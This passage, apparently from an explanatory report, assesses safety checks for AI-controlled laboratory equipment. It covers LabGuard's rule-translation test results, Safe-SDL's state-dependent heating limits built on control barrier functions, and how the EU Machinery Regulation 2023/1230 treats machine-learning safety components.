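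The team started from 203 rules and reworded them to make 812 examples. They tested the finished checks on recorded scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe:

| Who translated the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught (of 70) | Safe scenarios wrongly flagged (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern-matching program | 34 | 9 |
| LabGuard's trained model | 41 | 7 |
| People | 54 | 4 |

LabGuard's model missed 29 unsafe scenarios. For 16 of them, such as a reaction that heats itself, the library had no suitable check, so even a perfect translation would have failed. The model missed the other 13 because of translation errors. It also flagged almost a quarter of safe situations, and staff who see that many false alarms would probably start to ignore the warnings.

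The scenarios seem a weak test of whether the model translates numbers correctly. When the rules came from a type of document that the model hadn't seen in training, its score for writing the condition fell from 87.5% to 20.4%, but the share of unsafe scenarios caught hardly changed (58.6% and 58.2%). Yang and colleagues attribute this to much of the protection coming from running the right function at the right time. The score is also too harsh, since it can count "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. For a ramp rate, though, protection depends entirely on the number, and none of LabGuard's 15 rule types limits how fast a temperature may change.

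In Yang and colleagues' main result, training the model reduced unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated runs. The 39.5% baseline already includes checks that the model translated before training, so it isn't the rate for an unprotected robot. The pattern-matching program did better than that baseline, at 34.2%.

In another simulation, a robot poured liquid under conditions designed to cause trouble. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. A filter with fixed bounds on position and speed cut them to 0.9 by itself. The developers set those bounds themselves rather than taking them from translated rules. The team hasn't yet tested LabGuard on a physical robot.

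### Safe-SDL: limits that depend on the state of the apparatus

A fixed ramp limit lets a stage heat as fast at 255 °C as at 30 °C, even if the sample decomposes at 260 °C. *Safe-SDL* proposes limits that tighten as the hardware gets closer to a dangerous state.

It starts with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system may operate. In a laboratory, this is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "temperature below 260 °C" and "detector at least 50 mm from the sample". A control barrier function then measures the distance to the edge of the permitted region. For the heated sample, that distance is:

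h = 260 − temperature

The rule is that h may not shrink faster than a fixed fraction γ of its present value per minute. Since h shrinks exactly as fast as the sample heats up, this gives:

permitted heating rate = γ × (260 − temperature)

With γ = 0.1 per minute and the usual cap of 2 °C per minute for the glass plate, the rule fits on one line:

```python
permitted = min(2.0, 0.1 * (260 - temperature))   # °C per minute
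```

The cap of 2 °C per minute applies up to 240 °C. Above that, the permitted rate falls linearly to 1 °C per minute at 250 °C and to zero at 260 °C. With this reduction, the ramp from 25 to 250 °C takes about 114.4 minutes instead of 112.5.

If the model requests a higher rate, the method replaces it with the closest permitted one. The driver should report the change, as with any clipped value.

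The line also has two practical weaknesses. A heater stays hot after the power goes off, so the stage may keep warming even when the permitted rate is zero. To prevent overshoot, the calculation should use the temperature the stage would reach if the heater switched off now. If the sensor comes loose and reports "not a number", Python's `min` returns 2.0, the fastest rate allowed, so the driver has to reject such a reading before the line runs.

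*Safe-SDL* also sets out a procedure called CRUTD for each operation. The system creates a request, reads and locks the equipment, simulates the change, tests the result against the limits, and only then does the operation and checks that it worked. The reading step would help with the two-line heating script because it could detect the ramp rate left by the previous user, which the Duke filter can't. The procedure also uses "rollback", a database technique in which a failed change is completely undone, but in a laboratory this can only restore the set-point and can't repair a cracked sample.

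Most of this is a proposal. The evidence in *Safe-SDL* consists mainly of models' poor results on laboratory safety questions and descriptions of systems that other groups built. The poor results show that laboratories need protection, but not that this design provides it. The paper also describes a case where a simulation predicted that adding a catalyst all at once would cause a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the system made the model add it drop by drop over 30 minutes. The description doesn't name the reaction or the reactor and includes no measured temperatures, so it's better to treat the case as an illustration.

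### The EU Machinery Regulation

Some limits also have legal consequences. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machinery. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

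Manufacturers can assess compliance themselves for most machines. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor, two of which involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in.

The passage quoted by IBF Solutions also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover how the machine's behaviour is expected to evolve after sale. CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, adds that the machine must store data each time safety software makes a decision.

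The Next Web argues that an MHS file limiting a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, so its author may have written a regulated safety component. That could be true if the limit protects people and a company sells the software separately. But a fixed maximum speed doesn't learn or evolve, so it shouldn't need an outside assessor under the machine-learning categories. A camera system that uses machine learning to stop the arm when someone comes near might need one. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* suggests that even a model trained before sale may count as self-evolving if it adapts during operation.

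Much laboratory equipment falls outside the Regulation. The text reproduced by Certifico excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". On a plain reading, this exclusion covers a rig built for one experiment but not a robot arm from a catalogue. A device without moving parts isn't normally machinery at all.

| Equipment | Likely position |
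|---|---|
| Heating stage with no moving parts | Not machinery |
| Motorised rig built for one experiment | Excluded as temporary research equipment |
| Commercial robot arm with a fixed speed limit | Covered, with no outside assessor needed because of the limit |
| The same arm with a learning system that stops it near people | Covered, probably with an outside assessor |

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* is mainly meant to protect people. It also covers domestic animals and property "where appropriate", but a ramp limit that only keeps a sample from cracking is unlikely to count as a safety function. A CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the machine meets EU rules, therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has assessed that limit.
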